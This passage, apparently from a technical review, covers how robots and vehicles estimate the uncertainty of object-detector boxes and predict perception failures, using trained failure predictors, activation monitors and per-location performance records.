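| Trained head with dropout | 32.3% | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Five networks with trained heads | 33.2% | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Trained head with Bayesian merging | 36.6% | 13.1 | 9.8 |

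The trained head was far better than clustering alone. A cluster may contain only a few boxes, and if they happen to agree closely, the calculated variance is tiny and the loss is enormous. Dropout and ensembles added little to the trained head, perhaps because the large training set had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty.

Bayesian merging gave the best-calibrated boxes on the familiar images despite its doubtful assumption, possibly because the trained head's uncertainty estimates were too high and the error from merging offset this.

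In a test more relevant to predicting failures, Feng and colleagues checked whether a threshold on box uncertainty could separate correct detections from false ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and only Bayesian merging had an error rate substantially below 48%. A covariance can therefore describe the edges of correct boxes well and still be almost useless for judging whether a box is correct.

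### What likelihood training does to boxes

Harakeh and Waslander found that training with a likelihood loss makes some detectors overestimate their uncertainty. When the right variance is uncertain, overestimating it adds less to this loss than underestimating it by the same factor. In the earlier example, where the expected squared error was 4 m², a variance four times too small added 0.81 to the loss and one four times too large added 0.32.

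The effect depends on which candidates the detector trains on. DETR, which outputs a fixed set of boxes, trains on many candidates that overlap the true box poorly, and it learned the largest uncertainties. RetinaNet trains on fewer such candidates and was less affected. Faster R-CNN trains on the fewest and was hardly affected.

Their remedy was to train on the energy score, which is also a proper scoring rule. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are random boxes drawn from the predicted distribution and $z$ is the true box, it is

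$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z-z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z-Z'\rVert$$

For very wide distributions, this score grows in proportion to the standard deviation, whereas the likelihood loss grows only with its logarithm, so the score penalizes excess uncertainty more heavily. The change cut DETR's calibration error for boxes from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised its mean average precision from 37% to 40%. Faster R-CNN's results stayed almost the same.

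However, the wide distributions from likelihood training suited boxes that overlapped an object by only 0.1 to 0.5, and DETR scored better on these boxes with likelihood training than with the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander still recommend the energy score because good boxes outnumber bad ones by at least two to one. A designer who wants warnings of failure might choose differently, since the bad boxes are the ones that need a warning.

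A more serious problem with RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN was that when a box's overlap with the true box was below 0.5, their uncertainty fell as the box got worse. A threshold on uncertainty could therefore reject a slightly misplaced box and accept a badly misplaced one. Both detectors learn mainly from candidates with an overlap between 0.5 and 0.9. DETR trains on the whole range, and its uncertainty rose steadily with the error.

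Newer detectors use similar representations. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) gives each box four learned standard deviations. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) calculates a nine-by-nine covariance matrix for each three-dimensional box, covering its position, size, heading and velocity. These matrices leave out correlations between boxes, so they cannot represent an error that shifts every object together, such as one caused by a misaligned camera.

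Class and position errors are also related. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that distance, occlusion and poor image quality make an object harder both to classify and to locate. A robot should therefore not treat a confident class and a narrow box as independent evidence that a detection is right.

### Using the covariance on a robot

*Virtual Reality via Object Pose Estimation and Active Learning* (2022) used Bayesian merging with RetinaNet on a flying robot with an arm. It used RetinaNet because the detector could run in real time on the robot's small onboard computer.

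A planner can use a box's covariance by enlarging the obstacle. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, a detector predicts a variance for each coordinate of a three-dimensional box. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the possible errors in the obstacle's position on the ground, the planner extends every side by the distance $r$ for which

$$\Pr\big(\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \le r\big) = \eta$$

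The designer chooses the probability $\eta$. If both errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, $\eta = 0.99$ requires $r = 0.84$ m, so the planner treats a car 2 m wide as 3.7 m wide. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it treats the car as 2.6 m wide. Overestimating the variance can make a passable gap look blocked, and underestimating it can let the robot clip the obstacle.

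Chen and colleagues tested the predicted uncertainty on the KITTI driving dataset. The average error, measured as one minus the overlap seen from above, rose from 0.13 in the least uncertain group of boxes to 0.49 in the most uncertain. The relationship was looser for individual boxes, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The margin covers only errors in position, so the formula for $r$ does not account for a detector making a truck 2 m too short.

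The system can also consult a larger model in the cloud. Before doing so, it samples possible obstacle positions, plans a path for each, and estimates how much knowing the true positions would improve the plan, so an uncertain box far from the road does not trigger a request. In simulated driving, this method halved the number of requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, but the result does not show how much safety the enlarged obstacles add on their own.

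### Objects without a box

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box and no covariance, so the planner has nothing to enlarge. The detector's list of detections is the same as it would be for an empty road.

Most evaluations of box uncertainty leave out objects that the detector missed or located poorly. Harakeh and Waslander excluded missed objects, and Feng and colleagues calculated the box loss only for detections that overlapped an object by more than 0.7. When Feng and colleagues moved their detector with a trained head from BDD100K to another driving dataset, Lyft, its mean average precision for cars and people fell from 41% to 6%. The box uncertainty scores hardly changed, probably because they covered only the objects the detector still located well.

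PDQ counts missed objects, but calculating it requires knowing the true objects, so a robot cannot use it while driving. The simplest way to miss fewer objects is to accept boxes with lower confidence. In tests by Hall and colleagues, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced the share of objects missed by the most accurate detector from 33% to 19%, but raised its false detections from 4 to 26 per image.

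Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, used the low-confidence boxes to estimate what the detector had missed. Each box $i$ has a probability $r_i$ that its object exists and a distribution $p_i$ over the object's class and position. Boxes with $r_i$ below 0.1 no longer count as detections. Together they form an intensity, which gives the expected density of undetected objects:

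$$\lambda(x) = \sum_{i:\, r_i<0.1} r_i\, p_i(x)$$

The expected number of undetected objects is the sum of these $r_i$. If twenty boxes each have a probability of 0.05, the expected number is one, and the Poisson distribution the method uses gives a 63% chance of at least one undetected object. A robot could in principle slow down when this chance is high along its path.

For RetinaNet trained on the energy score, the intensity gave an estimate of 2.9 undetected objects per image, but the evaluation treated only about 0.2 per image as undetected, calculated from the published scores. For DETR trained on a likelihood for the whole set of objects, the estimate was 0.2, compared with about 1.0 in the evaluation. Neither estimate could be used as an alarm without correction. The intensity was not fitted to missed objects during training, so better estimates may be possible, but an object that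 produces no candidate nearby would still add almost nothing to $\lambda$.

Chen and colleagues use low confidence to flag unfamiliar objects. In simulation, their threshold flagged 61% of detections of object types absent from training and 11% of detections of familiar types. These rates again cover only objects that the detector drew a box around.

An object detector can return an empty list of detections, but a segmentation network gives every pixel a class and an uncertainty, even where it recognises no object. It can still label a pedestrian's pixels as road with high confidence, and every method in the earlier street-scene comparison missed some misclassified pixels.

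An occupancy grid divides the space around the robot into cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. It can therefore mark an overturned truck as an obstacle even if the network has no suitable class for it, and can leave a cell hidden behind a parked van marked as unknown instead of empty. The grid still depends on its measurements. If a depth network places the glass door from the earlier example at 10 m instead of 6 m, the grid marks the cells in between as free, including the one that contains the door. Detecting that error requires evidence from outside the grid, such as a sensor that responds to glass or a separate network trained on recorded misses.

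## Networks trained to predict another network's failures

Engineers can train a second model to recognise when the primary network fails. They run the trained primary network on images with known answers, record its error on each one, and train the second model to predict that error from information the robot will have at run time. The second model can learn from objects the primary network misses, for which that network outputs no bounding box and therefore no covariance. Its input can be the raw image alone or the primary network's activations.

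### Predicting failure from the image

In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) built ALERT, which predicts a vision system's failures from the input image alone. It describes each image with 14 standard sets of features, including colours, textures, edges and overall layout. If the system's output is either right or wrong, a support vector machine predicts which. If accuracy is graded, such as by the share of correctly labelled pixels, support vector regression predicts the value.

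ALERT used the same features to predict failures in segmenting images, finding the points where parallel lines in a room appear to meet, and scoring how memorable a picture is. It ranked images by reliability better than chance in every task. Among pictures from a ground robot, it flagged those with strong shadows or bad exposure.

To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues gave the system one point for a right output, subtracted $C$ points for a wrong one, and gave no points when it declined to answer. The system should always answer if $C$ is very small and never answer if $C$ is very large, so a predictor helps only in between. ALERT helped for any $C$ between 0.14 and 9 in the most favourable of six tests, and between 0.41 and 0.67 in the least favourable. A robot near pedestrians has to work with a $C$ far above 9, although its network should also fail much less often than the systems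 in these tests.

### Is difficulty easier to judge than the answer?

The argument for the image-only design is that a network may be able to recognise a difficult image even when it can't find the right answer. In the glass-door example, a predictor trained on the depth network's errors could learn that depth estimates inside door frames are unreliable, without being able to tell which frames contain glass. If half the door frames in a building contain glass, flagging every one would catch all of these errors, but half the alarms would be false.

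Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that if a model can predict the primary system's failures, engineers could presumably have used the same information to improve that system. A predictor that could tell glass from air would avoid the false alarms, but a depth network trained on the same labels should be able to learn the difference too.

One reply is that knowing an output is wrong often reveals little about the right one. This depends on the number of possible outputs. If a network only decides between "obstacle" and "no obstacle", a robot can reverse any output that a predictor correctly gives an 80% chance of being wrong, and be right 80% of the time. A depth map has thousands of values, so it can't be corrected by reversing it. Another reply is that training rewards a network for correct labels, but doesn't require its confidence to match its chance of being right.

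They also argue that the predictor can use information the primary system lacks. Many vision systems in 2014 classified small image patches, while ALERT used the layout of the whole picture. This argument is weaker for deep networks, which process the whole image and learn their own features. Zhang and colleagues' results already suggested that the benefit shrinks when the two systems use similar information, since ALERT beat chance by less on the memorability model, which used many of the same features.

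When the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often predicted failures better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores together worked better than either alone, so the image contained some information that the confidence score did not capture. In a separate test, with classifiers for attributes such as "wearing sunglasses" and categories absent from their training, ALERT usually beat the system's confidence. But there ALERT took the classifiers' outputs as input instead of image features, and its advantage came from training on recorded failures.

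*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) repeated the image-only design with deep networks, but its published results cannot be correct. Its primary network classified 64.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so if a predictor keeps 80% of the images, at most 80.1% of those (64.1/80) can be correct. The paper reports 80.1% for its predictor, which would mean the predictor never discarded a correct output. It also reports 81.1% for the predictor combined with the classifier's confidence, which is impossible.

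### The drone in the forest

Daftry and colleagues ran the best-known test of the image-only design on a robot, using a drone in a forest. Their predictor had two parallel streams of layers, one for single frames and one for optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames. Further layers combined the streams, and a support vector regressor turned the result into the failure score.

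The team collected 60,000 forest images in summer and winter with a stereo camera mounted beside the drone's single camera. The stereo camera measures depth by comparing two views, so it provided the reference for depth. The drone ran its usual depth estimation and the stereo system in parallel. Each image's training label was the share of candidate flight paths on which the two agreed about whether the drone would collide. The team trained on 50,000 images and validated on 10,000, keeping continuous sequences together so that nearly identical frames did not appear in both sets.

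Daftry and colleagues compared their predictor with the average variance of the depth estimates for three depth methods. The predictor was better at identifying images with large depth errors. For one method with particularly large errors, the variance did hardly better than chance. They conclude that predicting failure from raw sensor data is more effective than using a system's own uncertainty. However, only the predictor was trained on recorded failures, so the comparison does not show that the image itself is the better evidence.

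In flight, a high score triggered the sideways or vertical fallback. At 1.5 m/s, the drone flew an average of more than 1,000 m, or about 11 minutes, before a pilot had to intervene. The predictor helped more in dense forest.

These flights show that the predictor and the fallback worked together, but not how accurate the predictor was. The flights had no reference depth, so nobody could count misses or false alarms. The fallback also improved the images by avoiding rotation, so the same movements might have helped the drone fly further even at random times. A comparison with random alarms at the same rate would separate the predictor's effect from the fallback's.

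The images that triggered alarms included overexposed frames, frames taken during fast rotation and views of open ground unlike the training forest. The first two fit the argument about difficulty particularly well, because a model can recognise glare or fast rotation without knowing how far away any tree is.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

A predictor that reads activations can use what the primary network has already computed. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, developed one for classifiers, called ConfidNet. A classifier's usual confidence score is the highest probability it gives to any class. ConfidNet instead estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class:

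$$\mathrm{TCP}(x, y^*) = p(y^* \mid x)$$

If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the true class must have the highest probability, so the output is right. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, another class must have a higher probability, so the output is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a pedestrian a 60% probability of road, 30% of pedestrian and 10% of vehicle. The usual confidence is 60%, but the true-class probability is 30%, which is below the one-third threshold for three classes and so confirms the error.

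The robot does not know the true class, so ConfidNet has to predict the true-class probability. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier, attach five small layers to its second-to-last layer, and train the new layers on labelled images to minimise the squared difference between their output and the true-class probability. They then copy the classifier's convolutional layers and adjust the copy for the new task. This improved the results slightly, but every image has to pass through a second large set of layers.

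AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen good output, so 0.5 is chance. Across six tests, ConfidNet's AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.007 higher than that of ordinary confidence. In the road-scene segmentation test, ConfidNet scored 0.850 and ordinary confidence scored 0.844.

The true-class probability separates right and wrong outputs almost perfectly, but a network has to estimate it, and the accuracy of that estimate is the limitation. To give the pedestrian image a low score, ConfidNet has to recognise from the classifier's own features that "road" is wrong, which the classifier failed to do. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) found that adding more layers to ConfidNet left its performance unchanged.

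Good classifiers also make few errors for a failure predictor to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on held-out images, which should show the classifier's mistakes more realistically. On handwritten digits, the average precision for finding errors fell from 57% to 33%, because a classifier that is over 97% accurate makes few mistakes on a small held-out set. On a harder task with 100 classes, training on held-out images worked slightly better, possibly because the classifier was 96% accurate on its training images but only 66% accurate on held-out ones.

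### Traces of a missed sign

Activations can also contain evidence of an object that the detector missed. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, noticed that when a traffic sign detector missed a sign, its internal feature maps usually still responded at the sign's location. They trained a predictor to distinguish these responses from others in the background:

1. Take a feature map from the detector and find the regions with high activation where the detector drew no box.
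2. For each region, record the maximum value in each of 4,640 channels from 33 layers.
3. Pass these numbers to a classifier that decides whether the region contains a missed sign.

Both the detector and the predictor were trained on Belgian road images. On other Belgian images, with the threshold set to catch 80% of missed signs, 90% of the predictor's alarms were correct. An image classifier similar to ALERT, trained to recognise missed signs in the detector's rejected boxes, reached 49%. In simulated fog, the figures were 77% for the predictor and 26% for the classifier.

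The 80% covers only signs that produced a response in the feature maps strong enough for the first step to find. If a sign produces no response, the predictor never checks that location and the evaluation does not count a miss.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would be simpler, but the right threshold changes with the weather. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of signs in clear conditions, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Reducing the miss rate to 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every candidate box.

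### Image features against activations

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, compared the detector's activations with image features more directly by training the same type of classifier on each. They labelled a frame as a failure if the detector's mean average precision on it fell below a threshold. The activations came from the detector's last convolutional layer, summarised by the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel. The image features came from separate networks that others had trained to classify objects or places.

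The table gives the AUROC for the more accurate of their two detectors. For image features, it shows the better of the two separate networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean confidence | Image features | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

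Predictors that used activations did better than image-only predictors in every setting, but only slightly when they were trained and tested on KITTI. The image networks' weights were frozen, whereas Daftry and colleagues trained their whole predictor on recorded failures. An image-only predictor might have done better if it had been fully trained.

Much of what a predictor needs to learn on KITTI could simply be how many objects are in a frame. Rahman and colleagues tried the number of confident detections in a frame as a predictor, and its AUROC was 0.11. Reversing the ranking would give 0.89, which is higher than the trained predictors achieved. On a different dataset from the one used for training, the count was close to chance with either ranking.

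The predictor caught about 80% of failures on unfamiliar data, compared with 66% on familiar data from KITTI and 52% on familiar data from BDD100K. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictor becomes more useful in unfamiliar conditions. But the AUROC in the test from BDD100K to KITTI was 0.59, and a predictor with that AUROC can catch 81% of failures only if it also flags at least 28% of the good frames.

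### Several frames and several layers

Small changes in viewpoint can make a detector's precision jump from frame to frame, causing unnecessary alarms. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, therefore predicted average performance over ten frames, using activations from all the detector's convolutional layers. The predictor had to recognise when mean average precision over the window fell below 0.4.

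The study used separate data to train the detector, train the predictor and test both. With a 5% false alarm rate, the predictor caught 88% to 95% of the low-precision windows. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, while predictors using only the last layer or statistics of the detected boxes scored 0.53 to 0.75. The scores for box statistics are doubtful because the paper gives the same numbers for two different detectors, with two entries swapped.

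Average precision can also hide a dangerous miss. If a detector finds nearly every car in a ten-frame window but misses the only nearby pedestrian, its average precision over the window may stay above 0.4. Several later predictors use a stricter label, marking a frame as a failure if the detector misses any object.

Researchers have also tried to extract more information from the activations. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz et al., 2023) processed the activations before classifying them, and reduced the ratio of missed errors by 14% on the BDD dataset. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) studied detection with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and found that activations from earlier layers predicted errors better but required more computation.

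*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) lets the predictor learn which layers matter. Layer Feature Attention averages each channel over the image at four stages of the detector, converts the results to vectors of equal length, and passes them to a small transformer, whose attention mechanism sets how much each stage contributes. Keser and Knoll tested the method with two detectors, again labelling any frame with a missed object as a failure. The first three columns of numbers give AUROC.

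| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA | LFA miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four tests, but on the larger and more varied BDD100K dataset its AUROC was at most 0.016 higher than that of a classifier trained on the detector's confidence scores. Suppressing weak activations before classification, a step similar to the earlier processing by Yatbaz and colleagues, did not consistently improve on using the last layer directly.

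The 3% miss rate for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K depends on the chosen threshold. With an AUROC of 0.72, a predictor has to flag at least a quarter of good frames, and probably far more, to catch 97% of failures. On KITTI, the last-layer predictor missed 6% of DETR's failures, compared with 21% for LFA, even though LFA ranked frames better overall.

With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, averaging the four stages without attention gave an AUROC of 0.82. About half of LFA's improvement over the last layer therefore came from using several layers, and the rest from learning how to combine them. LFA gave the second stage the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, so the best layer for one dataset may not be the best for another.

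### Adding time to a lidar monitor

A pedestrian walking behind a parked van disappears gradually, so a sequence of frames may reveal a coming failure better than a single frame. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this with a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving dataset. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses any road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. TRIM summarises each activation channel with five statistics, including its mean and maximum, and passes the summaries of four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small network.

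Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of failures, the false alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%. The improvement was consistent across repeated training runs. However, the same monitor scored 0.736 on a different set of scenes, so the choice of scenes affected the score more than the extra frames did.

About 15% of the test frames were failures. In 1,000 frames, TRIM would raise about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones at this threshold. An alarm raises the probability of a failure only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 4%, but only a fifth of frames have no alarm. A threshold that catches only half the failures still flags 24% of good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as supporting evidence within a larger system, not as an alarm on its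 own.

The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Each frame was scored by its highest detection confidence, with a low value taken as a sign of failure. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one gets a very high confidence. Suppose one frame contains a single distant car, which the detector finds with a confidence of 0.7. Another contains ten cars, and the detector finds nine, one of them with a confidence of 0.95, but misses the tenth. The second frame is ranked as more reliable despite the missed car, because its highest confidence is 0.95.

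TRIM can also predict failures in later frames. A version using an additional layer had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. At 20 m/s, a warning 1.5 seconds early would give a car another 30 m to brake. However, if the detector has already been missing a car for two seconds, it will probably still miss it 1.5 seconds later. The test counts such a case as a successful prediction, so it does not show how often TRIM warns before a miss begins.

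### Cost, warning time and retraining

Predictors that read activations need little extra computation, because the primary network has already computed those activations. Rahman and colleagues' ten-frame predictor took 3.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 28 for the detector. TRIM's final network took 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, plus under a millisecond on a graphics processor to calculate the statistics. An image-only predictor has to extract its own features from every frame. If it is as large as the primary network, it roughly doubles the computation, although the robot can skip the primary network for images that the predictor rejects.

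An image-only predictor gains little warning time by running before the primary network. If the primary network is a detector that takes 28 milliseconds, the warning comes at most 0.6 m sooner for a car moving at 20 m/s. Averaging over several frames can delay the warning much more. In a ten-frame window, a sudden failure affects only one frame at first, so the average may take several frames to fall below the threshold. At ten frames a second, the car travels 2 m per frame.

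Both designs need retraining when the primary network changes. Daftry and colleagues call their method system-agnostic because it doesn't need knowledge of the depth system's internals, but its labels still come from one system's errors. If engineers fix that system's problem with glare, the old predictor will still raise alarms in glare, and it may miss new kinds of error that the update introduces.

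If a predictor reads the primary network's activations, updating that network also changes what the predictor's inputs mean. A channel that responded to wheels before the update may respond to shadows afterwards, even if the network's design is the same. The predictor can therefore fail on images where the primary network's output hasn't changed.

Retraining the predictor after an update to the drone's depth system would not require new flights, because engineers can reuse the recorded images and reference answers. They would run the new system on the 60,000 stored images, compare its depth maps with the stereo reference and train the predictor on the new errors. An activation-based predictor would also require access to the new network's internal layers, which a company that buys its perception system from a supplier may not have.

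## Predicting performance from place and conditions

A delivery robot or a bus may drive the same streets every day, so its operator can learn where its perception tends to fail. If a pedestrian detector mistakes a particular bike rack for a person on every drive, it will probably do so on the next one. The simplest predictor built from records of past failures needs neither the network's activations nor the current image, so it can warn of likely failures before the robot sets out. This approach assumes that perception performs similarly in the same place under similar conditions.

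### Performance records

Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, kept a performance record for each location along a route. A correct detection of a pedestrian counts as a success, and a false or missed detection counts as a failure. The detector's success rate $\theta$ at a location is unknown, so the record describes it with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. It starts as Beta(1,1), which makes every rate equally likely. After $k$ successes in $n$ observations, it becomes

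$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$$

The robot treats its perception as failing at a location if $\theta$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Let $P$ be the probability of this. Offering autonomy when perception is failing costs $L_{\text{offer}}$, and denying it when perception is working costs $L_{\text{deny}}$. The robot offers autonomy if that has the lower expected loss:

$$P\,L_{\text{offer}} < (1-P)\,L_{\text{deny}}$$

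Suppose the detector succeeded 8 times out of 10 at a junction. The distribution over its success rate is then Beta(9,3), with a 12% probability that the rate is below 0.6. If wrongly offering autonomy is three times as bad as wrongly denying it, the expected losses are 0.36 for offering and 0.88 for denying, so the robot drives itself. With 7 successes, the probability rises to 30% and the losses are 0.89 and 0.70, so the robot asks a person to take over.

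A threshold of 0.6 is lenient because a detector that is right 61% of the time counts as working. With a threshold of 0.99 and the same penalties, the robot would need 137 successes in a row at a location before driving autonomously there.

The cost ratio should also vary by place instead of being fixed for a whole route. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure reduces safety more in fast driving on an open road than at an intersection.

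Another weakness is that a frame with no pedestrian and no detection counts as neither a success nor a failure. If the robot drives down an empty street eight times without a false detection, the distribution is still Beta(1,1), the same as for a street it has never visited.

### Position or appearance

Gurău and colleagues tried two ways of selecting past observations. The first takes everything recorded within a fixed distance of the robot's GPS position. The second also requires the past images to look like the current one, so a robot driving at night relies mainly on observations made at night. To compare images, the second approach uses the navigation method from *Work Smart, Not Hard* (Linegar, Churchill and Newman, 2015), which stores several visual records of each place under different conditions and matches the live image against them. Because the second approach needs the live image,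 it can't predict performance before the drive.

The team tested both on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England. A car drove the same route eight times over six months, and the team used records from seven drives to predict performance on the eighth. They used a lidar detector instead of human labels. A critical error was an offer of autonomy despite a false or missed detection. With the threshold set so that the car drove itself on half the route, the critical error rate was 18.4% with position alone and 15.9% with position and appearance. These figures are for an older detector based on a support vector machine (SVM).

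Results at a fixed threshold of 0.6, with both kinds of error weighted equally, show how well the records separated good frames from bad ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Detector | Records chosen by | Route driven autonomously | Frames with an error, whole route | Frames with an error, where autonomy was offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Position | 7% | 43% | 21% |
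| SVM | Position and appearance | 41% | 43% | 30% |
| MS-CNN | Position | 17% | 51% | 41% |
| MS-CNN | Position and appearance | 33% | 51% | 43% |

The records clearly helped with the SVM. With MS-CNN, a neural network, performance on the frames where the robot chose to drive itself was only slightly better than average. Gurău and colleagues suspect that MS-CNN found some pedestrians that the lidar missed, which would have counted as errors. Its mistakes may also depend less on place and lighting than the SVM's do.

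The decisions were also too unstable for a human driver. With MS-CNN and a threshold of 0.7, the car switched between offering and denying autonomy about every metre, and the longest stretch it predicted correctly without switching was 55 m. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. At 10 m/s, the car travels 150 m in 15 seconds. A usable system would have to merge the short stretches into longer ones, and would then deny autonomy on many good frames or offer it on many bad ones.

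### Maps of where localisation works

The same approach works for localisation, in which a robot finds its position by matching the camera image to a stored map. In teach and repeat, an operator drives the robot along a route once, and the robot later follows that route on its own. In *Know Your Limits*, Churchill, Tong and colleagues (2015) mapped how far a robot can stray from the taught path before it gets lost.

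In one experiment, a robot learned a 110 m route through central Oxford, then repeated it while deliberately leaving the path every metre or two until localisation failed. A Gaussian process learned to predict the share of stored landmarks that the camera would match, given the position along the route, the sideways distance from the path and the path's curvature. The robot could stray several metres in an open area but got lost within a metre next to a wall, where a small sideways movement changed the view a lot. A planner can use the Gaussian process's uncertainty to distinguish places where localisation is known to fail from places that nobody has tested.

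On six further drives, the map predicted successful localisation with an F1 score of 0.974. This score combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that the map predicted. It can be high just because failures are rare. If localisation worked on 90% of frames, a map that always predicted success would score 0.947. The score fell to 0.905 on a drive where the robot cut two corners. The robot was inside the predicted safe area, but the model assumed that it always faced along the path, and its camera faced a different way.

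The map also applied to only one route. A year later, *Off the Beaten Track*, by Dequaire, Tong and colleagues, replaced the position along the route with a list of which of 1,310 visual patterns the stored image contained. On a route with training data, this did about as well as position, with F1 scores of 0.949 and 0.939. It could also make predictions for a route the robot had driven only once. When the team trained it on one route in an Oxford park and tested it on another, it scored 0.915. With the training and test routes swapped, it scored 0.799.

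The model made errors because a stored image doesn't record how reliably its landmarks match on later drives. In one place the image had 102 well-spread landmarks, so the model predicted good localisation, but few of them matched on later drives, when there were new shadows and the grass had changed colour. Elsewhere the model underestimated performance for an image with only about 40 landmarks, most of which were on the skyline and matched almost perfectly every time. A record of actual localisation results at each place would have corrected both predictions.

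### Planning around expected failures

A robot that can predict where its perception will fail can sometimes take another route. The planner in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* stores a travel time and a probability of failure for each edge in a map of connected locations. Suppose a 60-second route has a 20% chance of a failure that takes five minutes to fix, while a 90-second route has a 1% chance of the same failure. The expected times are 120 and 93 seconds, so the planner chooses the 90-second route.

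The planner stores each failure probability $p$ as log odds, $l = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After drive $t$ along an edge, it updates them with the new evidence $z_t$:

$$l_t = l_{t-1} + \log\frac{p(\text{failure} \mid z_t)}{1-p(\text{failure} \mid z_t)} - l_0$$

Here $l_0$ is the value before any driving. The evidence can be a failure that a person or another sensor reports, or a warning from a separate predictor based on the camera image. From data collected in other environments, that predictor learned which image regions cause depth errors and which of those errors lead to navigation failures.

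This planner completed more tasks than one that only counts past failures on each edge. It completed all 11 tasks in a maze, while the other completed 8. On a full building floor they completed 20 and 16 of 20 tasks, and in a simulated town 97 and 83 of 100. The image predictor can recognise a textureless wall it has never encountered, whereas a robot that only counts failures has to fail at a place before it can avoid it.

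All three tests took place in new environments, where a failure count is least useful. The image predictor's advantage should be smaller on a route the robot has driven hundreds of times. The predictor correctly predicted a little over 70% of failures, and most of its errors involved causes that looked unlike its training examples. A place record can help with some of these cases, because one reported failure at an unusual obstacle is enough to raise the estimated chance of failure on that edge.

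The later planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses only the current image. If no path avoids the regions where its perception model is weak, the robot backs up slightly and turns away from them. Because it keeps no record of places, the robot may encounter the same problem on every drive.

### When the same place gives a different result

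Some evidence supports the premise that performance depends on place. *Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (2026) tested whether a system could recognise places on the seafloor in images taken years apart. Successes clustered in particular areas, and at one site they were much more common over coral than over soft sediment. But the premise can fail in several ways.

On a first visit, the robot has no record for the location. With a threshold of 0.6, the Beta(1,1) distribution gives a 60% probability that perception is failing, so the robot asks for help even when both mistakes are equally bad. Two successes are enough to change that decision, even if a wrong offer is three times as bad as the other mistake. Predictions based on conditions rather than positions can carry over to new places. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) predicts errors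 from labelled operating conditions, although its accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data and the quality of the human labelling.

**Moved objects.** If the bike rack from the earlier example causes 20 false detections and the city then removes it, the detector needs 31 successes at that spot before the robot drives itself there again, even with equal costs, because the Beta update gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Planners for other tasks already allow for change. *Belief Roadmaps with Uncertain Landmark Evanescence* (Fuentes, Strader and colleagues, 2025) plans routes on the assumption that some mapped landmarks may have disappeared. *OSCAR* (2026) learns how long different kinds of obstacle tend to stay in place and uses this to decide whether to wait or take another route. A performance record could allow for change by giving less weight to old observations.

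**Updated detectors.** A record, like a trained failure predictor, applies to only one version of the network. After an update, engineers can rebuild the record from stored images, but if they kept only the counts, they have to start again.

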